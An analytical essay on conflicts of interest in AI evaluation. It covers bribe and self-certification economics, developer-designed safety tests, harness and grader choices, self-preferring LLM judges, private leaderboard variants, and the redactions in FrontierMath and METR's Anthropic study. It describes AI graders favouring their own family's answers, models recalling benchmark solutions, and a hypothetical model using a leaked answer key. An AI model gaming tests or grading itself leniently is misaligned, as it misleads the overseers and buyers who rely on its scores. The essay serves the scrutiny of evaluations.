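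Strausz worked out when a certifier would refuse a bribe. In his model, a new seller arrives in each period with a product of random quality. The certifier can test the product honestly for a fee, or offer a false top rating for a bribe and save the cost of testing. Buyers discover the true quality after using the product, and if the certifier lied, they never trust it again.

If the certifier charges $25 to certify the same products as before and testing costs nothing, sellers of products worth less than $50 don't pay for an honest certificate. Uncertified products are therefore worth $25 on average and sell for that. With a false top rating, a worthless product would sell for $100 instead of $25, so its seller would pay a bribe of up to $75. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per period from honest work, so the largest bribe equals six periods of honest income.

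If the best product is worth 1, the certifier stays honest when

λ(1 − p) ≤ [δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c)

where *p* is the fee and *c* the cost of a test. The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar due next period. The last term, λ, is the share of a bribe that the certifier can actually use, since a secret payment may have to take some roundabout form. The left side is the value of the bribe, and the right side is the present value of all future honest profits. With a fee of 1/4, free testing and no waste in the bribe, δ must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86. If each period is a year, the certifier stays honest only if it values next year's dollar at 86 cents or more today.

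Most businesses would meet that condition if they were sure of next year's work. But suppose a certifier values next year's dollar at 91 cents and sees a 10% chance of losing all its clients by then. Its effective discount factor is about 0.82, and it would earn more by taking the bribe than by staying honest. An AI evaluator that depends on one or two developers for its income could be in that position even with excellent staff.

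Strausz also found that honest certification may require a fee above the one that would otherwise maximise a monopolist's profit. Competition can be harmful because it divides the future work, so each certifier has less to lose by lying. If two certifiers shared the market equally at the same $25 fee, each would need a discount factor of 12/13, or about 0.92, to stay honest. This conflicts with the case for competition in Lizzeri's model, in which more certifiers may tell buyers more.

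For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that buyers will discover the truth. A bank may eventually learn that its assistant leaked account details, but nobody may notice a dangerous ability that no customer has tried to use. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the certifier's future income would have to be worth ten times as much to keep it honest. The required discount factor would rise from 6/7 to 60/61, or about 0.98.

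Testers can also gain business from a reputation for leniency if the party being tested chooses the tester. Dranove and Jin describe smog inspectors who may pass a failing car because a reputation for easy passes attracts more drivers. Many local authorities send anonymous testers to check the inspectors. An AI evaluator could face the same pressure if developers hired it and preferred a lenient report.

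### When the certifier belongs to the seller

A developer doesn't need to bribe a tester that it owns, and it gains directly from a flattering score through higher sales. In Strausz's terms, λ is 1, because nothing is lost in passing money to someone else. His example is Sony Pictures, which was fined $325,000 in 2002 for inventing favourable reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. He notes that the fine was for claiming the reviews were independent, as Sony was free to praise its films under its own name.

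A certifier weighs a bribe against future fees, but a seller that tests its own product weighs extra sales now against lost sales later. Strausz analyzed this choice for sellers who announce their own quality. The seller of a worthless product can gain $100 by claiming it is perfect. If the seller stays honest, it can expect an average of $50 from each future sale. If it sells in every period and buyers always discover a lie, honesty is at least as profitable as lying when the discount factor δ is at least 2/3.

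The frequent seller's threshold of 2/3 is easier to meet than the outside certifier's 6/7, because the seller has $50 a period to lose and the certifier has only $12.50. If *m* sellers take turns, each sells less often and its threshold rises to (2/3)^(1/*m*), which is about 0.82 for two sellers, 0.87 for three and 0.96 for ten. In this example, an outside certifier becomes easier to trust once there are three sellers, because it earns fees from all of them and would lose all those fees by taking a bribe from one.

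A large AI developer looks more like the frequent seller, since it sells access to its models every day. If customers caught OpenAI fixing Promptfoo's scores, OpenAI could lose far more than the tool is worth. This is a serious argument for trusting a developer-owned tool, but it depends on customers discovering the lie. If buyers discovered only one lie in ten, the frequent seller's threshold would rise from 2/3 to 20/21, or about 0.95.

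A shared tool gives its owner a second business to lose. Suppose a lenient grader would bring a developer $50 million in extra model sales, but if caught, the developer would lose $20 million in tool business and $400 million in model business. Cheating is profitable if the chance of discovery is 10%, since the expected loss is $42 million, but not if the chance is 20%, since the expected loss is then $84 million.

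If a separate company owns the tool, it gains nothing when the developer sells more models, so it has no reason to risk its $20 million unless the developer pays it. If secret payments were easy and cost nothing, the two companies together would face the same gain and losses as the single owner, and separate ownership would make no difference. Separate ownership is useful mainly because it makes bribes harder to arrange in practice, since both companies must agree and the payment may leave evidence. In Strausz's model, if half of every bribe were wasted, the outside certifier's threshold would fall from 6/7 to 3/4.

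People who work for the developer may also have reputations of their own. Dranove and Jin mention financial analysts who assess share offerings while working for the investment banks that handle them. Dranove and Jin suggest that this practice could last if an analyst's name can be separated from the bank's and the analyst becomes known for accuracy. Promptfoo's founders and staff might likewise protect their own reputations for accuracy. But if users don't know who owns the tool, a separate name can also hide the conflict of interest, as it did with Sony's fake reviews.

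### When the seller designs the test

The earlier examples involve hidden or falsified results, but a seller can also gain by choosing a favorable test and reporting the result honestly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and must report everything the investigation finds. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, yet she convicts more often than she would if the investigation always revealed whether the defendant was guilty.

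Their numbers can also be applied to AI. Suppose that 30 of 100 models are safe, and a buyer will accept a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the buyer rejects all 100. With a perfect test, the buyer accepts only the 30 safe models. The best test for the sellers passes all 30 safe models and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 models that pass are safe, which just meets the buyer's threshold, so the buyer accepts all 60.

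The sellers can't do better than this. If one more unsafe model passed, a model that passed would have slightly less than a 50% chance of being safe, so the buyer would reject them all. Failing a safe model would only lose a sale.

In this example, the share of models that pass equals the share that are safe divided by the buyer's threshold. At a 50% threshold, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If the buyer insists on 80% confidence, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%. The test then passes only 7.5 of the 70 unsafe models on average, or about 11%. A more demanding buyer therefore gets a stricter test, even though the seller designs it.

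A seller could produce the 60% pass rate by leaving out some tasks. Suppose 40 of the unsafe models leak account details in ordinary chat, while the other 30 do so only when they read an uploaded letter. A test of only chat messages would pass 60 models, and the seller could truthfully publish every message and score.

A buyer who knows how the test was designed isn't fooled by it, but gets less information than a perfect test would provide. Without any test, rejecting every model is the right decision for 70 of the 100. With the seller's test, the buyer correctly accepts 30 safe models and correctly rejects 40 unsafe ones, which is also 70 right decisions. A perfect test would make all 100 decisions right. The seller's test therefore doubles sales compared with a perfect test, but leaves the buyer no better off than having no test.

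A buyer who doesn't know how the test was designed can end up worse off than with no test. The buyer who insists on 80% confidence might do so because accepting an unsafe model does four times as much harm as accepting a safe one does good. If this buyer sees 60 models pass the looser test and accepts them all as safe, the 30 safe models bring a benefit of 30 and the 30 unsafe ones do 120 in harm, which leaves the buyer 90 worse off than if it had rejected every model.

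Sellers gain from such a test only when buyers would otherwise refuse the product. If 60 of the 100 models were safe and buyers still required 50% confidence, they would accept every model untested. No test could increase sales, and an accurate one would reduce them, so a developer whose models customers already trust may prefer a test that nobody fails. A rival who designed the test would want buyers to reject as many models as possible. The rival's test could fail all 40 unsafe models and 39 of the safe ones, and buyers would still be right to reject the models that failed, because just under half of them would be safe.

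Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the buyer sees which test the seller chose and that the seller can't change it later. They give the example of clinical trials, where researchers must register the design before enrolling patients if they want a major medical journal to consider the results. Their conclusion still holds if the seller can hide a result, as long as the buyer knows which test the seller ran and can verify any result the seller reports.

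The assumption most likely to fail for AI is that buyers know the test's design. Readers of a developer's safety report often can't see all the tasks, the harness settings or the grader's instructions. If they believe every pass anyway, the developer can make the test as easy as it likes. But if they realise that the developer could have secretly made the test easier, they may ignore passes altogether, and the developer then sells none of the 100 models, including the 30 that are safe.

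A developer with sceptical customers therefore has a commercial reason to publish the design or let an outsider inspect it.

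## How control of the tools can shape a test

A developer that controls an evaluation tool can decide which tasks to include, how the harness runs them, which grader scores the answers, how many attempts count and when to retire the test. Researchers have measured how much most of these choices can change a score, and the effects range from a point or two to more than fifty. Developers can often produce these effects without owning the tool.

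### Which tasks go in

The simplest way to raise a score is to pick easier tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared many pairings of models and harnesses across benchmarks and found that differences between the benchmarks accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Within a single coding test, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the model explained only 2.7%. A pass rate therefore means little to readers who don't know how hard the tasks were.

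Removing even a few tasks from a test can noticeably change a model's score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software bugs that AI developers have widely used to advertise their models' coding ability. The research group Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks that it has validated on its own machines, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. If a model solved 400 of the 500 tasks, or 80%, and the 16 missing tasks were all ones it failed, its score would rise to 82.6%. The best published score on this test rose by six points in the six months before February 2026, so the increase would look like more than two months of progress. Epoch AI had a technical reason for leaving those tasks out, but a developer could give a similar reason for removing tasks that its own model fails.

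Easier tasks raise every model's score, so to beat its rivals a developer needs tasks that suit its own model or access to the tasks before the test. Owning or funding a test can provide that early access, as funding FrontierMath did for OpenAI. A developer can also choose which results go into its launch announcement without owning any test, and it can shape a shared test it didn't create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had engineers review 1,699 problems from SWE-bench, which was already public, and keep 500. Other developers then adopted OpenAI's selection.

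### How the harness runs the tasks

The harness determines which tools an AI agent has and how many attempts it gets, so a score depends on both the model and the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified with xAI's own harness than with SWE-agent, a public one.

On HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose harness, while a version of GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points. But OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points on the same switch. A developer would gain most by running its own model in a harness built for that model and comparing the result with rivals' scores from a general-purpose harness.

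Gaps in scores can also come from uneven effort. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full one. Engineers who work with one model every day know how to present tools to it, and they may spend much less time getting a competitor's model to work.

The average effect of a harness is much smaller. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* estimated that the best and worst harnesses differed by 8.7 points out of 100 after adjusting for model and benchmark, while the best and worst models differed by 45.1. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice among three harnesses explained 0.3% of the variation in success. If about half the runs succeed, that is a typical difference of under three points between harnesses, compared with about eight between models. Scores for two of its three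 models barely changed between harnesses, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two.

These averages are consistent with the large gaps because a harness that helps one model may hurt another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that whether a harness helped or hurt depended on the model, and that no harness was consistently best. A developer could therefore gain an advantage just by choosing a harness that suits its own model.

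How much the choice of harness changes a ranking depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses (higher values mean closer agreement). It estimated agreement at 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) changed one setting in τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and kept the tasks and the simulated customer the same. GPT-4o solved between 40% and 67% of the tasks, depending on which of four built-in strategies it used. Some of the reported differences are probably chance, because there were only 15 tasks and random variation could move a score by about 13 points.

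Ownership isn't necessary for this kind of advantage, since xAI could use its own harness on a public test. But an owner gains control of the harness that other people use by default. Outsiders can limit the effect by running every model in the same harness. Willison (2026) reported in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that SWE-bench's operators had just run the current models this way, using one small agent program.

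### Which grader scores the answers

Language models that grade answers tend to favour their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so a model would not appear to favour itself just because it wrote better answers.

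All eight judges ranked their own answers better than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. For example, if the others ranked an answer fifth on average, a judge with the average bias would rank its own answer slightly better than fourth. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so bias towards a brand name is an unlikely explanation.

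These questions had no answer key, so the self-favouring judge might sometimes have been right. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using tasks with results that a computer could check, such as whether a program passed a given test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it when GPT-5 had written the code as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. Part of the difference may arise because strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, but the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three groups of answers that were harder to judge.

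The same researchers measured the effect on final scores with HealthBench, a test of medical chat. They compared each judge with a majority vote of five models and adjusted for the judge's overall leniency. As judge, GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by about 2.0, which would shift a comparison of the two by about 2.6 points in GPT-5's favour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its own score by 1.5 points and GPT-5's by 1.9, so it didn't favour itself over GPT-5.

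Some judges show no bias of this kind. The two Llama models, from Meta, were relatively hard on their own HealthBench answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, taking a majority vote among several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

Promptfoo's default grader depends on which company's access key the user has. According to Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric*, an Anthropic key selects Claude Sonnet 5, a Google key selects Gemini 2.5 Pro and an OpenAI key selects GPT-5. The GPT-5 entry is probably out of date, because *Model-graded metrics* and Promptfoo's guide to using OpenAI models both name GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader.

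A bank that has only an OpenAI key and tests an assistant built on an OpenAI model will therefore get an OpenAI grader unless it chooses another. Anthropic's and Google's customers get their own supplier's grader in the same way, so the rule is not evidence that OpenAI has biased the tool in its own favour. But the rule does tend to pair a model with a grader from the same family, and researchers have found favouritism most often in such pairings.

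In Promptfoo, a model grades its own answers if users name it in a particular default setting as the model under test and don't name a grader. Promptfoo's documentation explains this and shows how to avoid it. It also warns about a lenient scoring default. If the grader returns a score but no verdict, and the user hasn't set a pass mark, any score above zero passes, even 0.1 out of 1.

Users can change the grader with one option, so this way of shaping a test doesn't depend on who owns the tool. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models were the most common graders in studies of medical AI. A university that uses one of these models to compare OpenAI's models with others could favour OpenAI without having any connection to the company.

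### How many attempts count

A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions, each with a true score of 1200, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each measured score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 15 points above the true score, so the chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The best of the ten will therefore be at least 15 points too high about half the time, and 15.4 points too high on average.

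The advantage grows slowly with more variants:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Excess if the standard deviation is 5 points | Excess if it is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

The best-known case comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much as chess federations rate players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard.

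"The Leaderboard Illusion," a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, looked for unreleased models by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the unnamed models who they were. It identified 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the release of Llama 4, along with 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories. Developers could test variants privately and didn't have to publish every score.

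The researchers then tried this themselves by entering two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of the votes, but four other models scored between the two copies. The researchers also entered two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This second gap may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

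LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error. This is correct, since a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each score has a standard deviation of about 11 points. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from this kind of chance difference.

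LMArena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also simulated the benefit of private testing, and their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, since testing more variants can't lower the expected best score. LMArena pointed out that the result depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table if each score has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

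The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing is a fault. LMArena argued that private testing helps developers find the model people like best, and called this "a positive thing", according to The Decoder. That argument is reasonable when the chosen variant really is better, but users benefit only if the developer releases it. In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the publicly available version separately.

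Private testing also gave developers more of the visitors' requests, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI 20.4%. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result might not carry over to its own human voters.

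The platform, now called Arena, has since changed some rules. By 30 April 2026, the date of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes had arrived after release. A developer that wanted a score shortly before release had to confirm in writing that it would release the same model. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both rules and requires the model to be available worldwide. It also drops a line that let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, when Arena tested a public model.

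New votes gradually correct a lucky score. If Arena adds them to the old ones, an 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to under 3 after 9,000. But Arena hasn't adopted the researchers' main proposals to publish every score and strictly limit the number of private variants, such as to three at a time. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

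Privileged access gave the developers an advantage even though none of them owned Chatbot Arena. LMArena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. A developer that owned the platform would have a further advantage, because no outside operator would know how many scores the developer had discarded.

### When to retire a test

OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026 that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended that other developers stop too. Its engineers had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, to be seriously flawed. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. In one case, the test checked for a function with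 a particular name, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

If nobody could solve those 82 tasks fairly, the highest score a model could fairly reach would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so better models had little room to stand out. OpenAI also found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for at least one of them used knowledge from later software release notes.

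This is good evidence that the test was no longer useful. OpenAI published examples that reflected badly on its own models as well as its rivals', and Epoch AI also labels the test as flawed. But OpenAI had commercial reasons to move on too, since a test on which scores have almost stopped rising does little to promote a new model. The audit also concentrated on tasks that an OpenAI model tended to fail. This helps find tasks whose tests reject correct answers but is likely to miss those whose tests accept wrong ones, and correcting only the first kind of error can only raise scores.

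The choice of replacement involves a similar conflict. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. It also said it would invest in privately written tests, such as GDPval, whose tasks come from professionals in various fields. Keeping tasks private makes models less likely to train on them, but also makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check. Retiring SWE-bench Verified probably served both accuracy and OpenAI's interest, and the case for accuracy was strong enough to justify it.

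OpenAI had influence because it had curated the test and was a prominent developer that reported scores on it, but it couldn't stop others from using the public tasks. When OpenAI closed its Evals product, however, customers had to rebuild their tests elsewhere. Ownership therefore matters more when a developer retires a hosted tool than when it retires a public set of tasks. A developer that owned a private test could also drop it just as its own model began to fall behind, and outsiders might have no way to keep using it.

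### Deliberate bias and shared blind spots

Most of these effects could occur without anyone trying to bias the result. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) studied judges from four families of freely downloadable models. No judge graded its own answers, but each gave answers from other models in its family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Human ratings of the same answers didn't explain the difference.

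Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it reads, and text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them, piece by piece, as text from other families. Controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, but it could explain the preference without any instruction from the developer.

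A model's makers and its testers can share blind spots. SWE-bench Verified suggests that honest reviewers easily miss errors. Three experts checked each of its tasks in 2024, but OpenAI later found dozens of tasks that rejected correct solutions. Self-interest is a poor explanation for these mistakes, because they lowered the scores of OpenAI's own models.

Separate ownership helps mainly with deliberate bias. If OpenAI sold Promptfoo and the new owner kept GPT-6 Sol as a grader, any preference the grader had for OpenAI's style of answer would remain. Switching to another company's grader might remove that preference, but it wouldn't stop an owner from leaving out attacks that its own model handles badly.

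The studies cited here measure how results change when someone alters the tasks, harness, grader or number of attempts, but none tests whether developers make more favourable choices after buying a toolmaker. The large effects show that an owner could bias a test substantially, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has done so with Promptfoo.

Researchers could test this more directly with Promptfoo, whose old versions are still available under the open-source licence. They could run the last version from before the March 2026 announcement and a current one on the same models from OpenAI and its rivals, using the same grader for both. If OpenAI's models did relatively better under the newer version, researchers would then need to find out which tasks or settings had changed. The cause might still be innocent, for example if OpenAI's engineers had added attacks they had already learned to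 defend against.

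## What the owner of the results discloses

Even a fair test can mislead outsiders, because whoever holds the transcripts decides who may read them. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, but the transcripts show that it found the answer key on the test machine for 15 of those 60. Outsiders who receive only the total will report 60 in good faith, although anyone who read the transcripts would report 45.

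Contracts extend this control to people outside the company. A confidentiality term can stop an evaluator from publishing a score, describing the evidence behind it or naming the client. OpenAI's contract for the FrontierMath benchmark kept the company's name secret for a time, and Anthropic's terms for a recent outside study let Anthropic withhold most of the key evidence.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI wanted a mathematics test hard enough to challenge the best models, and writing one was expensive. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI approached several possible funders and ended up working with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can read the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set of 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model on the problems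 and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before announcing its o3 model that December. Until then, readers could not know that the problems belonged to a company whose models the test would score.

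OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while the best earlier score was 2.0%. It featured the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a one-sentence footnote in a revised version of its paper. The footnote didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

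More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch AI running the test. Epoch AI says its contract with OpenAI always allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and accepts that it should have done so more systematically.

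Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But a developer can benefit from an answer key without training on it. Unlike rivals without the answers, the developer can score many versions of a model in private, keep the settings that do best and report the final result truthfully.

The held-out set was meant to let Epoch AI check for such an advantage, since OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not their solutions. The check is useful but weak for small effects. If a model can solve 25% of problems of this difficulty, chance alone would give the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. The model would have to do about 13 points worse on the held-out problems before Epoch AI could be fairly confident that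 the gap wasn't luck, so a five-point advantage would probably go unnoticed. Epoch AI was also still finalising the set when it explained the arrangement, after OpenAI had announced its score.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure close to Epoch AI's. The gap is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though it does show that the advertised score came from a set-up that customers couldn't buy.

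Readers learned about the lower score because the contract allowed Epoch AI to publish its own results. An evaluator with this right can correct a developer's headline score even when the developer owns every question. If OpenAI had also controlled which scores were published, 25.2% might have remained the only published score for o3.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

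Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more access than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

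METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic let METR publish these findings, which are uncomfortable for a company that has warned about AI speeding up its own development.

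Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said these cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

METR had kept the right to tell readers when Anthropic used this power and whether a finding depended heavily on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers where the gaps are, but METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

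METR's conclusion is much stronger than the public evidence alone supports. That evidence centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These figures alone don't rule out that Anthropic had barely sped up. METR had further evidence for its estimate of roughly two, but readers can't examine most of it.

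METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought them an acceptable trade-off for getting the report at all. He also suggested that Congress should obtain the full version.

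Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Evidence about what makes AI research faster would interest any competitor, and helping competitors go faster could increase the risk that METR was studying. But this reason applies most strongly to the evidence that best explains the acceleration, and sceptical readers need that evidence most. Outsiders also can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or only spares the company embarrassment.

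Anthropic has accepted part of this criticism. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White replied for the company on 4 December that it couldn't give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026). White called the loss of outside checking "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

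METR's earlier work shows that redactions can be much less damaging. Its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. METR's Lucas Sato said none of these cuts affected the conclusions. In another 2025 review, METR read both the full and the redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's choice of redactions, which gave readers an outside opinion on whether the cuts were fair. In November 2026, by contrast, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions but didn't endorse it.

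### Public and private versions of the same finding

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with private ones. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that a true figure above two was "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

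The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The difference is small, but it affects how people judge the company's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

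METR had found a different problem in Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research was very low. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about using the models, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse for the survey to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

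One miscounted answer could easily be an honest mistake. But readers of the public report couldn't have found it from the total, and a company has less reason to recheck a total that supports its case. For its revised review, METR also had a private supplement with the survey questions and some internal monitoring results, as well as non-public evidence from an earlier review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

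### The dispute over who approves a report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic shouldn't edit the main findings that outside reviewers publish. OpenAI publicly took a similar position days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had privately been seeking much tighter control over evaluators.

*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the Reuters report, which relied on two people who knew about the talks. They said both companies feared that reviewers working inside their offices would expose trade secrets or take them to rivals. Until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what those reviewers could publish. One of the sources added that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

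Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its work with reviewers. It said evaluators it had worked with before had chosen their own methods and decided what to publish. But it confirmed that it kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and reviewers could tell readers when the cuts were large.

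Anonymous accounts of unfinished negotiations are limited evidence, and positions can change before anyone signs a contract. Anthropic's reply is firmer evidence, because it confirms that the company can block a new firm's report. New firms also have the most to lose by displeasing a large client. Reviewers might leave out findings they expect Anthropic to refuse, so the company could influence what they write without ever rejecting a report.

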